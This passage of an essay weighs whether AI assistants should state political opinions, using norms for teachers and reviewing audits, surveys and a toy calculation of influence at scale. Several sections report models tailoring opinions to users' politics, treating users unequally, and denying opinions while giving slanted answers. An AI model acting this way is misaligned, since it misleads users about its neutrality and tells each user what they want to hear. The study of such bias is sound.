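GPT-5.5 gave answers in favor of abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care, and it gave exclusively right-leaning arguments only once. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Google also couldn't reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. But the Post asked every question five more times and found the results fairly stable.

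Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. That's reasonable, although Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers under the same length limit. A less obvious problem is that the Post told the models not to write in the first person. A model that took a side couldn't write "I think the Supreme Court got this wrong", which would at least mark the view as an opinion, and had to write that the decision should be overturned. The test therefore shows which way the models lean when they have to be brief, but not how often they would present an opinion as a fact in ordinary use.

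Gemini's score also shows why balance shouldn't be the only aim. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. A teacher who believed the question was settled would not rate Gemini more highly for including that argument.

### What comes out before a refusal

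Conversations with an assistant rarely consist of a single 30-word answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested longer conversations, using scripts in which otherwise identical users revealed different politics. On abortion, the user made a series of liberal, conservative or undecided statements, asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The study included 7,500 conversations with six systems, on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

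Two AI judges sorted the replies by whether the system gave a view as its own, refused to give one, or asserted one side as correct. Discussing both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, so that category includes what a teacher would call withholding. Asserting one side as correct, which is close to what Ms Wishner did, was rare on the contested topics and common on climate change, where it is usually appropriate.

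GPT-5.5 refused to give an opinion on abortion only 7 percent of the time, which seems to conflict with the Model Spec's rule about open moral questions. The other five systems refused between 76 and 100 percent of the time. The judges scored the systems' opinions from 0 (ban abortion in all cases) to 10 (allow it in all cases). GPT-5.5's opinions varied with the user's politics, averaging 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones.

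The systems that usually refused to give an opinion had often shown a lean already. DeepSeek and Mistral declined to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions. Timoneda also scored their replies to the user's last statement before the question. DeepSeek averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones, and Mistral averaged 3.7 and 8.3. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the differences are large. A teacher who behaved this way would agree with each pupil's opinions, then refuse to give her own because teachers shouldn't take sides.

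This differs from seepage in a classroom, because Ms Wishner's slips presumably all favour the same side. DeepSeek's replies moved towards the user's view, so they reveal a tendency to agree more than an opinion. That may be worse for the user, because the system supports a view they already hold and then claims not to take sides.

Claude Opus 4.8 was uneven in a different way, giving a view in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5 percent or less of its answers to anyone else. Some of those views were liberal and some were conservative, so it wasn't simply taking the users' side. But users couldn't have known that people with different politics were treated differently, because each saw only one conversation, whereas pupils in a class would notice if their teacher answered only the conservatives.

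Most of the systems did better on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it, and four gave climate sceptics almost the same answers on climate change as they gave people who accepted the science. Grok 4.3, the main exception, scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics.

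Timoneda reached the commercial models through the developers' programming interfaces, so the results may not match what people see in the companies' apps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also served as the judges, although the main results held when either judge's scores were used alone. The figures for systems that mostly refused are based on few answers, only 65 in Claude's case. The evidence that refusals don't make an assistant neutral is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of any one system's lean.

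### When stated politics and slant come apart

Students who know that Ms Wishner is a Democrat can at least guess which side her slips will favor. An assistant's stated politics may not help users predict which side its slips will favor.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes that ask how far the taker agrees with a series of statements. Arya, which the social media company Gab built to be conservative, gave conservative answers to almost every question. Yet in the Washington Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

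The two tests took place months apart, so Gab may have changed the model between them. Or training may have changed the model's quiz answers but left its explanations much the same, because choosing "strongly agree" from a list is a very different task from explaining an issue in a few words. If so, a user who knew Arya was conservative and tried to allow for it would have corrected in the wrong direction.

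Quiz answers are also a doubtful measure of what a model would say if someone sincerely asked for its view. The Brookings researchers repeated their request up to five times when a chatbot refused, and nearly all the chatbots answered after one or two reminders. Gemini kept refusing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. When Sonnet 4.5 did answer, it sometimes said its choice was arbitrary. When the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers varied on 42.5 percent of the questions, so it may not have had a stable opinion on those to disclose.

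### Whether neutrality is impossible

Some researchers think that these failures follow from what neutrality is. Jillian Fisher, who led the experiment in which people divided up a budget with biased versions of GPT-3.5, is one of them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make a philosophical argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Every answer to a political question takes a position, because even a moderate view is a view.
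2. Refusing to answer takes one too, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger.
3. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, and so it favours people who hold them.
4. So no response to a political question is neutral.

There is also a technical argument that AI models may fail to be neutral. People with political opinions write the text that models learn from and rate the models' answers during training. Models also choose their words partly at random, so even a model that was neutral on average could give a lopsided answer in a particular conversation.

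The premise about moderate views confuses taking a moderate position with taking no position. Banning some rifles and allowing others is a moderate policy, and someone who recommends it has taken a side against people who want all of them banned or none. Explaining the case for and against a ban without choosing doesn't recommend any policy. Timoneda declines to score refusals as centrist opinions for the same reason. The premise about inaction, like the complaint that neutral teachers protect the status quo, applies only to refusing to discuss an issue.

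An explanation can be neutral between supporters and opponents of the rifle ban without being neutral about everything. Neutrality depends on values, but the two sides can share some values, such as tolerance.

The technical argument is more convincing, and it supports a more modest conclusion, which is that some slant will always remain. Fisher and colleagues largely accept this. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and suggest eight ways of getting closer to it:

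- In a single answer, an assistant could refuse, give related information without answering, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased.
- Across all its answers, it could treat every user alike or reflect each user's own politics, or its developer could publish its biases.
- Across the whole market, people could choose among assistants with different leanings.

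Each of these approaches has drawbacks. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an assistant might avoid the question by stating the current share, 30 percent, but the user could take that as an endorsement of 30 percent. Presenting every reasonable view makes answers long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

Reflecting each user's politics is also the opposite of treating every user alike. GPT-5.5 reflected users' politics a good deal when it gave liberals and conservatives different opinions on abortion. This favours no side overall, but it seems odd to call it neutral, because each user gets a biased answer and most will think it is the assistant's considered view.

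### Approval from both sides

Another approach is to let the people who disagree decide whether an answer is fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) takes this idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that everyone involved would accept the account of their own view as accurate, even if they reject the other views.

Stray rejects the simpler standard that a neutral assistant never changes anybody's mind, and it would be a poor standard for teachers too. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

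Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the Wikipedia idea into a measurement. Take all the answers that an assistant might give about the rifle ban, and let s₁ be the average approval of an answer among supporters of the ban and s₂ the average among opponents, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The method has two steps:

1. Discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
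2. From those, choose the answer with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

Suppose one answer scores 0.40 with both sides and another scores 0.70 with supporters and 0.68 with opponents. The first answer's scores are equal, but step 1 eliminates it because both sides prefer the second. Without step 1, an answer that everybody disliked equally would count as ideal.

To test this, the researchers recruited 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions on 20 issues, including gun control and abortion. The questions came from Reddit posts, and some were angry or loaded. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided answers, and balanced answers that gave each side a short paragraph. Participants said where they stood on an issue and how much they approved of an answer, without knowing which model had written it.

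| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer scored best on the researchers' measure for 60 percent of the issues. Grok's usual answers were about as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less.

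People's ratings of their trust in the model closely tracked their approval. Compared with the balanced answer, arguing for a person's own side raised approval by only about 0.06, while arguing for the opposite side lowered it by about 0.21. An assistant that takes sides therefore gains a little approval among people who agree and loses much more among people who don't.

These averages include some hard cases. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote that on school vouchers there were "not two sides of this coin". Another participant liked Grok's answer on gun control because it stated its position immediately and didn't sugar-coat it.

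The one-sided answers were advocacy, so they probably reduced trust more than a brief disclosure would. None of the answers gave a balanced explanation and then added a sentence such as "on the whole, I lean against the ban". That approach, known as committed impartiality, might bother people much less than a one-sided case.

Approval is also a poor test of truth. If assistants had to satisfy both sides about whether humans are warming the climate, people who deny it could lower the score of an accurate answer. Stray and colleagues avoid this by using only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon. But somebody first has to separate open questions from settled ones, and Stray's suggestion that a position counts if many people hold it resembles the behavioural criterion. Balanced approval is a good test of how an assistant handles a question already known to be open.

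### Whose teacher is it?

Adults show a similar preference for balance in their attitudes to teachers, though they apply it somewhat inconsistently. *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools* (Torres, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 537 adults from March 2025. In the survey, 57 percent said public schools should not promote any specific political views, 16 percent wanted schools to promote conservative views, 9 percent wanted liberal ones, and 18 percent didn't mind.

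Many people doubt that schools live up to this. Nearly half said they didn't know what their local schools were doing, but 69 percent of those who thought they knew believed the schools were promoting liberal or conservative views.

The survey also included an experiment in which respondents read about a tenth-grade government teacher who tells his students how he voted in the 2024 presidential election. Each respondent read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the teacher had voted for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris or an unnamed candidate. Among Democrats and Republicans, 55 percent called the disclosure unacceptable when he had voted for the other party's candidate, compared with 35 percent when he had voted for their own party's candidate.

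The teacher did the same thing in each version, so many people seem to have been judging his politics as well as his conduct. Torres points out that this could make schools diverge politically. Parents in a conservative district would complain about a liberal teacher but not a conservative one, and the reverse would happen in a liberal district, even if everyone sincerely believed in neutrality.

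However, people didn't welcome disclosure by their own side either. Only about 27 percent called it acceptable, and the rest of those who didn't object said they lacked the information to decide. The partisan gap also disappeared when Torres sorted people by their opinion of Trump instead of by party, so its size is uncertain. The experiment tested disclosure of a vote, which is the kind schools have most reason to forbid. People might object less to a teacher who said they leaned against a rifle ban.

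### What students accept

Students seem more comfortable with disclosure. In Hess and McAvoy's study, 79 percent of the 518 students surveyed agreed that it is fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions about issues in class. This suggests that teachers needn't expect to lose most students' trust by giving an opinion. It doesn't show that students are more tolerant than adults, because the students answered more than 15 years before Torres's survey and were asked about issues instead of candidates.

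Students whose teachers mostly lectured were more in favour of disclosure than students in classes with a lot of discussion. McAvoy and Hess suspect that a provocative opinion livens up a lecture, while students who feel that a discussion belongs to them care less about what the teacher thinks. If so, the students who most want to hear a teacher's opinion may have the least practice in arguing against it.

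Liebertz and Giersch (2021), in *Political Professors and the Perception of Bias in the College Classroom*, used survey experiments at two public universities to test how students react to a professor who disagrees with them. Expressing a political opinion didn't make a professor less appealing, and it made the professor more appealing to some students. But when students thought a professor's ideology was particularly intense, those with opposing views found the class much less attractive. They were indifferent between a moderately political professor and a nonpolitical one.

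This fits what Hess and McAvoy's students said about teachers who push their views, and it supports the distinction between disclosure and advocacy. It also gives a practical reason to say "I lean against the ban" instead of "the ban is an outrage", since strong feeling seems to put students off more than disagreement does. But a student can like the sound of a class, and even enjoy it all semester, without ever telling the professor that they disagree.

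### Who keeps quiet

The evidence that disclosure silences dissent is much weaker than one would expect from the argument about grades. Some of the seniors Mayhew and Rockenbach surveyed felt pressure to align with their professors' politics, but that doesn't show that they hid their views. Their professors may also have done more than disclose their opinions.

Elliott's interviews with Stenhouse's silent pupils come closest to documenting self-censorship as it happened, but their teacher hadn't told them what he thought. They might have talked more freely if he had said that he too disagreed with some of the readings. So withholding a view can also silence students, if they guess it wrongly.

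A school could measure this fairly easily by having Mr Ford's students write down their opinions anonymously before they debated the rifle ban. If 12 of them opposed the ban on paper and only four spoke against it, something was keeping the others quiet, perhaps shyness or their classmates. Comparing classes whose teachers had disclosed a view with classes whose teachers hadn't would show how much of the silence was due to the disclosure.

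Users of an AI assistant have less reason than students to hide their views, because they have no classmates listening and no grade to protect. But Timoneda's results give them a different reason, which is that GPT-5.5's answer to a question about abortion is likely to move towards a user's politics once the user reveals them. Someone who wants to know what it would say to a person it knows nothing about should ask before revealing their own.

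### Whether a declared view is safer

Declaring a view helps a listener only if it predicts the slant in what the speaker says next. A teacher's stated view often does. Ms Wishner's politics, for example, probably change little over a school year, so students who know them have some idea what to watch for. But if Niemi and Niemi are right, the teachers who most need to warn their students don't realise it, and those who volunteer a warning will tend to be the ones who were already careful about what they said.

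An assistant's declared view may predict very little. GPT-5.5 would have declared one view of abortion to a liberal and another to a conservative. Arya's quiz answers and explanations had opposite political leanings. A declaration can also become outdated. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok released before July 2026 and found that the older one accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer one accommodated only conservatives. The average score barely changed if refusals counted as neutral, so a simple measure of bias would have missed the shift.

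Even an accurate declaration gives limited protection. In one experiment, a short warning that a model was biased against participants' own party made it 28 percent less persuasive, and participants argued back more. The warning helped, but most of the effect remained, and people may be less wary of a model that is biased in their favour. Stray describes another experiment, from early 2024, in which models discussed politics and included their "own subjective thoughts". Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but people of all political orientations became slightly more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

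Fisher and colleagues suggest a better kind of declaration, a "political nutrition label" that would list an assistant's leanings on different dimensions and their possible sources. Hindi (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarisation at the University of Michigan, also wants companies to be clearer about the values in their systems. A label based on thousands of test conversations would be more reliable than an assistant's own account of its politics. It could show that answers about guns tend to favour one side, or that the assistant agrees with users more than it should. But a company that can measure a slant well enough to put it on a label can usually reduce it, and should try that first.

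A declared view is safer than the same view disguised as a fact, because the listener can see that there is something to disagree with, but it isn't safer than an explanation without the slant. If Mr Ford told his class that he leaned against the rifle ban and then left out the best argument for it, his students would know his opinion but not the argument. Someone reading an assistant's summary at home would have the same problem, and might have no classmate to supply the argument.

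## Which reasons for teacher restraint apply to AI assistants

Most arguments about what teachers should say depend on facts about the classroom, and they apply to AI assistants only where those facts also hold for the assistant's users. Someone reading an assistant's summary at home, for example, has no classmates, but also no exam to pass or timetable to follow.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the norms of human relationships, such as teacher and student, should "carry over" when an AI takes one of the roles. In one example, a lonely and depressed user confides in a chatbot, which says it can't discuss personal matters and suggests looking elsewhere. That reply would be a failure in a mental health app but might be reasonable from a maths tutor, so the role matters. The paper doesn't discuss political opinions, but we can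 use the same approach by identifying the facts that make restraint sensible for teachers and checking whether they are true of assistants.

### Adults who chose to ask

Schools restrict teachers partly because pupils are children, but most people who use AI assistants are adults. McAvoy notes that the limits may differ even for university instructors, because their students are adults. Concern about young users is a reason to set a separate default for teenagers, but not to withhold opinions from adults.

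Weber's students and Deborah Mayer's pupils also had to be in the room, whereas a user can close the app. When one student asks Mr Ford what he thinks about the rifle ban, the whole class hears the answer, including those who would rather not know. An assistant's answer reaches only the person who asked. However, asking for an opinion at the end of a conversation doesn't mean the user agreed to a slanted summary at the beginning.

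The argument about grades hardly applies to AI assistants, except for tutors that mark essays. If anything, the assistant is the one under pressure to please. It might oppose the rifle ban because its user does, much as a student might write an essay against the ban to please Mr Ford. Timoneda explains that human raters rank a model's answers during training and tend to prefer agreeable ones, so models learn to agree with users. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* adds that people who ask about politics may be ambivalent, angry or testing boundaries, and that a model guessing what they want to hear will drift towards agreement.

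This reduces the value of users' ability to answer back, which Weber's students lacked. If the assistant gives way, the user can't tell whether the objection was good.

The argument from authority holds up better. Earp and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could ever have real authority over anyone, since authority may require moral responsibility, but they think people may come to defer to systems that keep showing competence. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) lists "over-trust in AI authority" among the risks of AI tutors, although its tests covered only maths, physics and chemistry. Users could easily come to over-trust AI assistants on politics too. A user whose assistant has explained three court judgments correctly has good reason to trust its account of a fourth. The user may then also trust its opinion of the rifle ban, although explaining case law correctly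 doesn't qualify it to weigh lives against rights.

Giving the assistant a humbler role probably wouldn't change this much. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes how school teachers set up an AI for their classes. When teachers specified a role, they most often chose tutor or coach, but some made the AI a peer. Even in that role, an AI that has read every Supreme Court opinion is still likely to win most arguments.

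The remaining worry was that students who hear an answer will stop working one out. Schools exist to teach people to reason, but people often use assistants for other purposes. In an example from Hazra and colleagues, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, and the tutor replies that x is 5 and shows the working. Hazra and colleagues call this reply correct, clear and "pedagogically harmful". An engineer with a deadline would call it helpful. But a voter who asks about the rifle ban differs from the engineer, because the answer depends on her own values, which the assistant can't look up.

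### One speaker and 100,000 listeners

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives a reason for restraint that hardly applies to a single teacher. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Suppose 100,000 people rate their support for the rifle ban from 0 to 100. Their ratings are evenly spread, so the average is 50, and everyone above 50 would vote for the ban. In the first case, 1,000 teachers speak to 100 people each. Half the teachers support the ban, half oppose it, and each moves every listener two points towards the teacher's side. In the second case, one assistant that opposes the ban speaks to all 100,000 people and moves each one two points towards opposing it.

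| Toy calculation | 1,000 teachers, evenly split | One assistant, against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| People who move two points up | 50,000 | 0 |
| People who move two points down | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Average support afterwards | 50 | 48 |
| Votes for and against | 50,000 to 50,000 | 48,000 to 52,000 |

Each listener's views shift by the same amount in both cases, but only the teachers' influence cancels out, because they disagree with one another while the assistant always says the same thing. McAvoy's school where every teacher wears the same campaign button has this problem on a small scale.

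More generally, if a share *p* of the speakers support the ban, the rest oppose it, and each moves listeners *d* points toward their own view, average support changes by *d*(2*p* − 1). The change is zero if the speakers are evenly split and the full *d* points if there is only one speaker. Real teachers are rarely split evenly. If the Democrats (41 percent) and Republicans (12 percent) on the flagship universities' faculties pushed in opposite directions and everyone else kept quiet, a hypothetical two-point effect would shift average support by about 0.6 points.

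The problem would exist even if the company had no political bias. If the assistant and each of the 1,000 teachers chose a side by tossing a coin, the teachers would almost always leave the average within 0.2 points of 50, but the assistant would move it by two points in one direction or the other.

If an assistant agreed with everyone and so moved each user two points further in the direction they already leaned, the average score would stay at about 50, but typical supporters would go from 75 to 77 and typical opponents from 25 to 23. The company could then truthfully report that its assistant favoured neither side, even though its users had moved further apart.

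The two-point effect is the weak part of this calculation, because the large effects in persuasion experiments came mostly from assistants that argued for a side, and a bare opinion may have a much smaller effect. If it has no effect, reaching 100,000 people doesn't change that. A slanted summary with a two-point effect would produce the same result, so the calculation supports fixing summaries at least as strongly as it supports withholding opinions. On a settled question, such as whether humans are warming the climate, a large audience is a reason to answer clearly.

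Competition between assistants could in theory make their political leanings cancel out, which Fisher and colleagues call "neutrality through diversity". This would require assistants that lean in different directions and users who don't just choose the one they agree with. Both conditions look doubtful. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. Users can also choose their assistant, unlike students, who are mostly assigned their teachers. Free Systems cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these leave them less informed.

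### Nobody else in the room

Stenhouse's model of the teacher as neutral chair depended on pupils to supply the disagreement. An assistant talking to one user has no group discussion to chair, so if the conversation is to include other people's views, the assistant has to supply them.

This strengthens the case for giving opposing arguments more than the case for withholding an opinion. An assistant that says it leans against the ban can still give the best arguments for it, and so provide some of what a dissenting classmate would. Withholding its opinion would not by itself give the user those arguments.

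Users also can't compare answers as classmates can, so they may not notice when an assistant treats people differently. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19 percent of those asked in English.

When an assistant tailors its arguments to one person, nobody else hears them, so nobody can point out what they omit or that the assistant told a neighbour the opposite. This is a better reason to worry about tailoring than the common fear that tailored arguments will be impossible to resist. The evidence for that fear is thin, since personal details added less than one point to persuasion in the largest experiment.

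### The company behind the assistant

Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" because a company usually runs the system. They compare this to a patient whose doctor is paid by an insurer with its own interests. The company decides how the AI responds, can change it or switch it off, and profits from continued use. Earp and colleagues are mainly concerned with users who become dependent on or attached to an AI, but the point also matters for political opinions.

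Teachers also have an employer, and under *Mayer* an American school district can tell them what to say. But a district usually has no commercial stake in political questions. An AI company has a stake in some of them, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm, or how much tax data centres should pay. A teacher asked about a ballot measure to raise teachers' pay would have a similar conflict of interest, but the students would know about it, whereas users may not know what an AI company has lobbied for. An assistant has an extra reason to withhold its opinion on such questions, and it should mention the company's interest whether or not it gives one.

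Companies may also adjust their assistants' political answers to suit a government. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic rewards what it considers neutral answers during training, and that these can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder takes this as a sign that Anthropic is responding to political demands in the United States. The phrase is weak evidence of that, because a company trying to correct a real left-leaning slant might reward it too. It is also a problem that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

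The argument that public schools must not take sides doesn't apply directly to a private company. Fisher and colleagues point out that companies have free speech rights, and Gab was free to build a deliberately conservative assistant. But a company that advertises its assistant as balanced has made a promise that its users can hold it to.

### Whether an assistant has a view to disclose

Mr Ford had a view on the rifle ban before anybody asked. He would give the same answer if the student reworded the question, and would presumably vote that way. Researchers can test whether an assistant's answers are similarly consistent without deciding whether it is conscious.

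Many of the political positions that AI models express are not stable. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reviews studies in which a model's measured position changed with the wording of the question, the answer format, the persona it was given or the identity of the user. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are generally steadier, but that all models remain sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the answer options. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that on issues involving countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt was in. A teacher whose position changed with the language of the class would not have much of an opinion to share, and the same is true of a model.

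Other results suggest that some positions are fairly firm. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, a 2026 study, had models vote on real motions and then reworded the instructions. Smaller models occasionally switched sides, but larger ones were highly stable, and the models' broader leanings persisted. Alali and colleagues also found that no prompting technique changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

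These findings are compatible if a model can have a general leaning without a fixed opinion on each issue. Timoneda cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. People can also have a general leaning without settled opinions. A man who calls himself a conservative may never have thought about high-capacity magazines, and if a pollster asks, he may make up an answer and give a different one next month.

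A developer could test whether its assistant has a view on the rifle ban by asking about it 1,000 times, varying the wording, the language and the user's apparent politics. If 950 answers opposed the ban, the assistant could truthfully say that it leans against it. If 520 did, "I'm against it" would suggest a conviction when the answers were almost evenly split. If the assistant opposed the ban with conservatives and supported it with liberals, much as GPT-5.5's answers on abortion roughly matched users' politics, it would just be agreeing with users and would have no view to report.

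Whether an assistant has a view to disclose depends on the question. If a rule required assistants to be open about their opinions, they would often have to invent them.

### Whether "I have no opinions" is honest

The sentence may well be true if it means that the assistant feels no convictions, and Earp and colleagues assume that current systems have no subjective experience. But a user who wants to know whether the answers are slanted will probably take it to mean that they aren't, which is sometimes false.

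*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) gives an example of how replies can show a political slant without stating an opinion. OpenAI's o1-mini replied "That's great!" to a user campaigning for Joe Biden, but told one campaigning for Donald Trump that this "can be a significant commitment". Claude 3 Sonnet told both that it had no personal opinions on political candidates. These are single replies from old models, so the difference could be due to chance. But if the difference were consistent, o1-mini could not honestly have claimed to favour neither candidate.

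An assistant's denial that it has political opinions isn't good evidence of neutrality either. OpenAI is trying to stop ChatGPT from acting as if it had personal political opinions, according to an October 2025 news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. A model that has learned not to claim opinions will deny having them whether or not its answers favor one side. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes early tests in which ChatGPT sometimes said it had no personal opinions and then gave a viewpoint.

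As a harmless control, Timoneda asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every system went along with the user's taste. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than a missing capacity. An assistant that will take a side on pizza but says it is unable to take one on abortion gives the wrong reason for declining.

Anthropic's rules let Claude keep an opinion to itself, but they treat deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. Claude can therefore say "I'd rather not take a side on this", but saying only "it's complicated" may break the rules. The first reply is also true whether or not the assistant has a view, so a developer can use it without first running 1,000 tests to find out.

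### Whether an assistant can set an example

Some of the best arguments for disclosure were about the example that teachers set. McAvoy mentions the view that teachers should show students what a politically engaged person looks like. An assistant can't do that, because it has no vote and will never live under the law it is discussing or have to face a neighbour who disagrees. Earp and colleagues argue that AI systems have no welfare at stake in an interaction, and note that most people don't regard them as morally responsible.

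This also weakens Hare's argument about the courage to admit a mistake. An assistant risks nothing when it says "good point, I was wrong", and it may just be agreeing with the user again. Journell's argument about tolerance has a similar problem. A teacher with strong opinions who treats opponents fairly is impressive because doing so is difficult. An assistant can be endlessly patient with everybody, so its patience is a less useful model for people who lose their tempers.

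Warnock's point about reaching a conclusion partly applies to AI assistants. An assistant can show how someone might get from evidence to a decision without needing an opinion of its own: "If you think a ban would save few lives and you give the right to own these rifles a lot of weight, you should probably oppose it. If you think it would prevent many mass shootings, that may outweigh the right." The user sees the whole argument, including the step where values come in.

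Some of the reasons for teachers to disclose their opinions do not apply to AI assistants, and neither do some of the reasons to withhold them. A teacher who never disclosed a view might deprive students of something, but it is harder to say what an adult loses when an assistant explains the arguments fully and then declines to take a side.

### Who decides what is settled

If an assistant is to answer settled questions and leave open ones to the user, someone has to decide which are which, and at present the developer does. Timoneda points out that writing rules for political answers means deciding which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. Companies disclose only part of that process, and they can change the rules without notice.

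Teachers also judge which questions are settled, often badly, but other people can overrule them. If Ms Wishner keeps presenting her view of Obama's economy as fact, a parent can complain and the head can sit in on a lesson. In England, a school governor took the government to court over a climate film. A user who thinks an assistant has treated an open question as settled can send feedback, but it goes to the company that made that judgement.

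The US government now sets political conditions for the models it buys, and researchers run audits, so Timoneda slightly overstates the case in writing that nobody outside the companies checks the political content of their systems. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on Anthropic's rules, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better. But such an audit only tests whether a model follows the rules, so a model could score 100 percent even if the rules treated an open question as settled.

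Developers have one advantage over teachers because they publish rules that anybody can read, while few teachers write down which questions they consider settled. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that Anthropic can't quietly rewrite its constitution, because discussion of it will spread through the text that later models learn from. This may make changes easier to notice, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to stop them. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution also generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users, a priority that a school would have to justify if it treated its pupils the same way.

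Governments are not obviously better judges, since the people who run them want to win elections. In his order on federal AI, President Trump named one side's ideas as dogma. Developers, like teachers, can follow expert bodies on factual questions but not on moral ones. They should therefore keep the list of settled moral answers short and publish it with their reasons. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* calls for giving users ways to challenge an assistant's answers, and warns that people with better access to developers could have too much influence over what counts as neutral. An outside panel drawn from across the political spectrum could hear such challenges. It would make mistakes, but the developer wouldn't be the only judge of its own list.

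Keeping the list of settled questions short matters more for a developer than for a teacher, because a developer's mistake reaches everyone who uses the assistant. If one teacher wrongly treats a question as settled, another teacher may discuss it properly with her students the following year.

### The case against the benchmark

A critic could accept all of this and conclude that teachers are the wrong comparison. Most of the reasons for teachers to hold back don't apply to assistants, whose typical users are adults who chose to use them and aren't being graded. Assistants have other reasons for restraint, such as that they speak to millions of people and that a software update can change their politics, and these mostly don't apply to teachers. If both should usually withhold their opinions, that is close to a coincidence, and someone who reasoned from teachers to assistants would reach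 the right conclusion for the wrong reasons.

The comparison could also draw attention away from the most important decisions about assistants. The debate about teachers is largely about what one person should say to one class, while an assistant's developer sets a policy for millions of conversations, including many in which nobody asks for an opinion. A developer who took the classroom as a guide might train the assistant to decline politely when asked for its view, but never check whether its summaries favor one political side.

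Calling an assistant a kind of teacher might make people trust it too much. Earp and colleagues note that how people frame AI systems can shape law and policy, and it could also shape users' expectations. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* stresses how much education depends on human relationships, and compares learning without them to an online coding course that people don't finish. Tech and Social Cohesion proposes a different model, the conflict mediator, who engages fairly with every side without treating them all as morally equivalent. A mediator has no curriculum and doesn't try to improve anyone's reasoning, so this model may suit an adult who only wants to understand why her brother votes differently.

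This is a strong case against copying the rules for teachers, but a weaker one against learning from them. Educators have spent decades distinguishing between disclosing a view, advocating it, and slanting the facts. Those distinctions don't depend on the listener's age or on who pays the speaker. Educators have also found that teachers can steer a class without stating a view, which the critic fears developers will overlook. The mediator comparison is also incomplete, because a mediator can usually leave the facts to the parties, while people come to an assistant largely to learn the facts. Teachers have to explain the facts and also deal with disagreement about values.

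Professional judgement is the hardest part of the norms for teachers to transfer to AI assistants, because the people who write an assistant's rules will never meet its users. But the assistant can often find out what a user needs by asking one question. A user who has read both sides and wants her reasoning tested needs a different answer from one who wants to be told how to vote.

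## When an assistant should give its opinion: six worked cases

The debate about whether teachers should share their views has produced four main positions: withhold them, disclose them and give rival views a fair hearing, decide based on the state of the evidence, or judge each case by its context. Defenders of these positions were mostly writing about classrooms, so the answers in this table are inferences from their arguments. The sample replies further down are invented.

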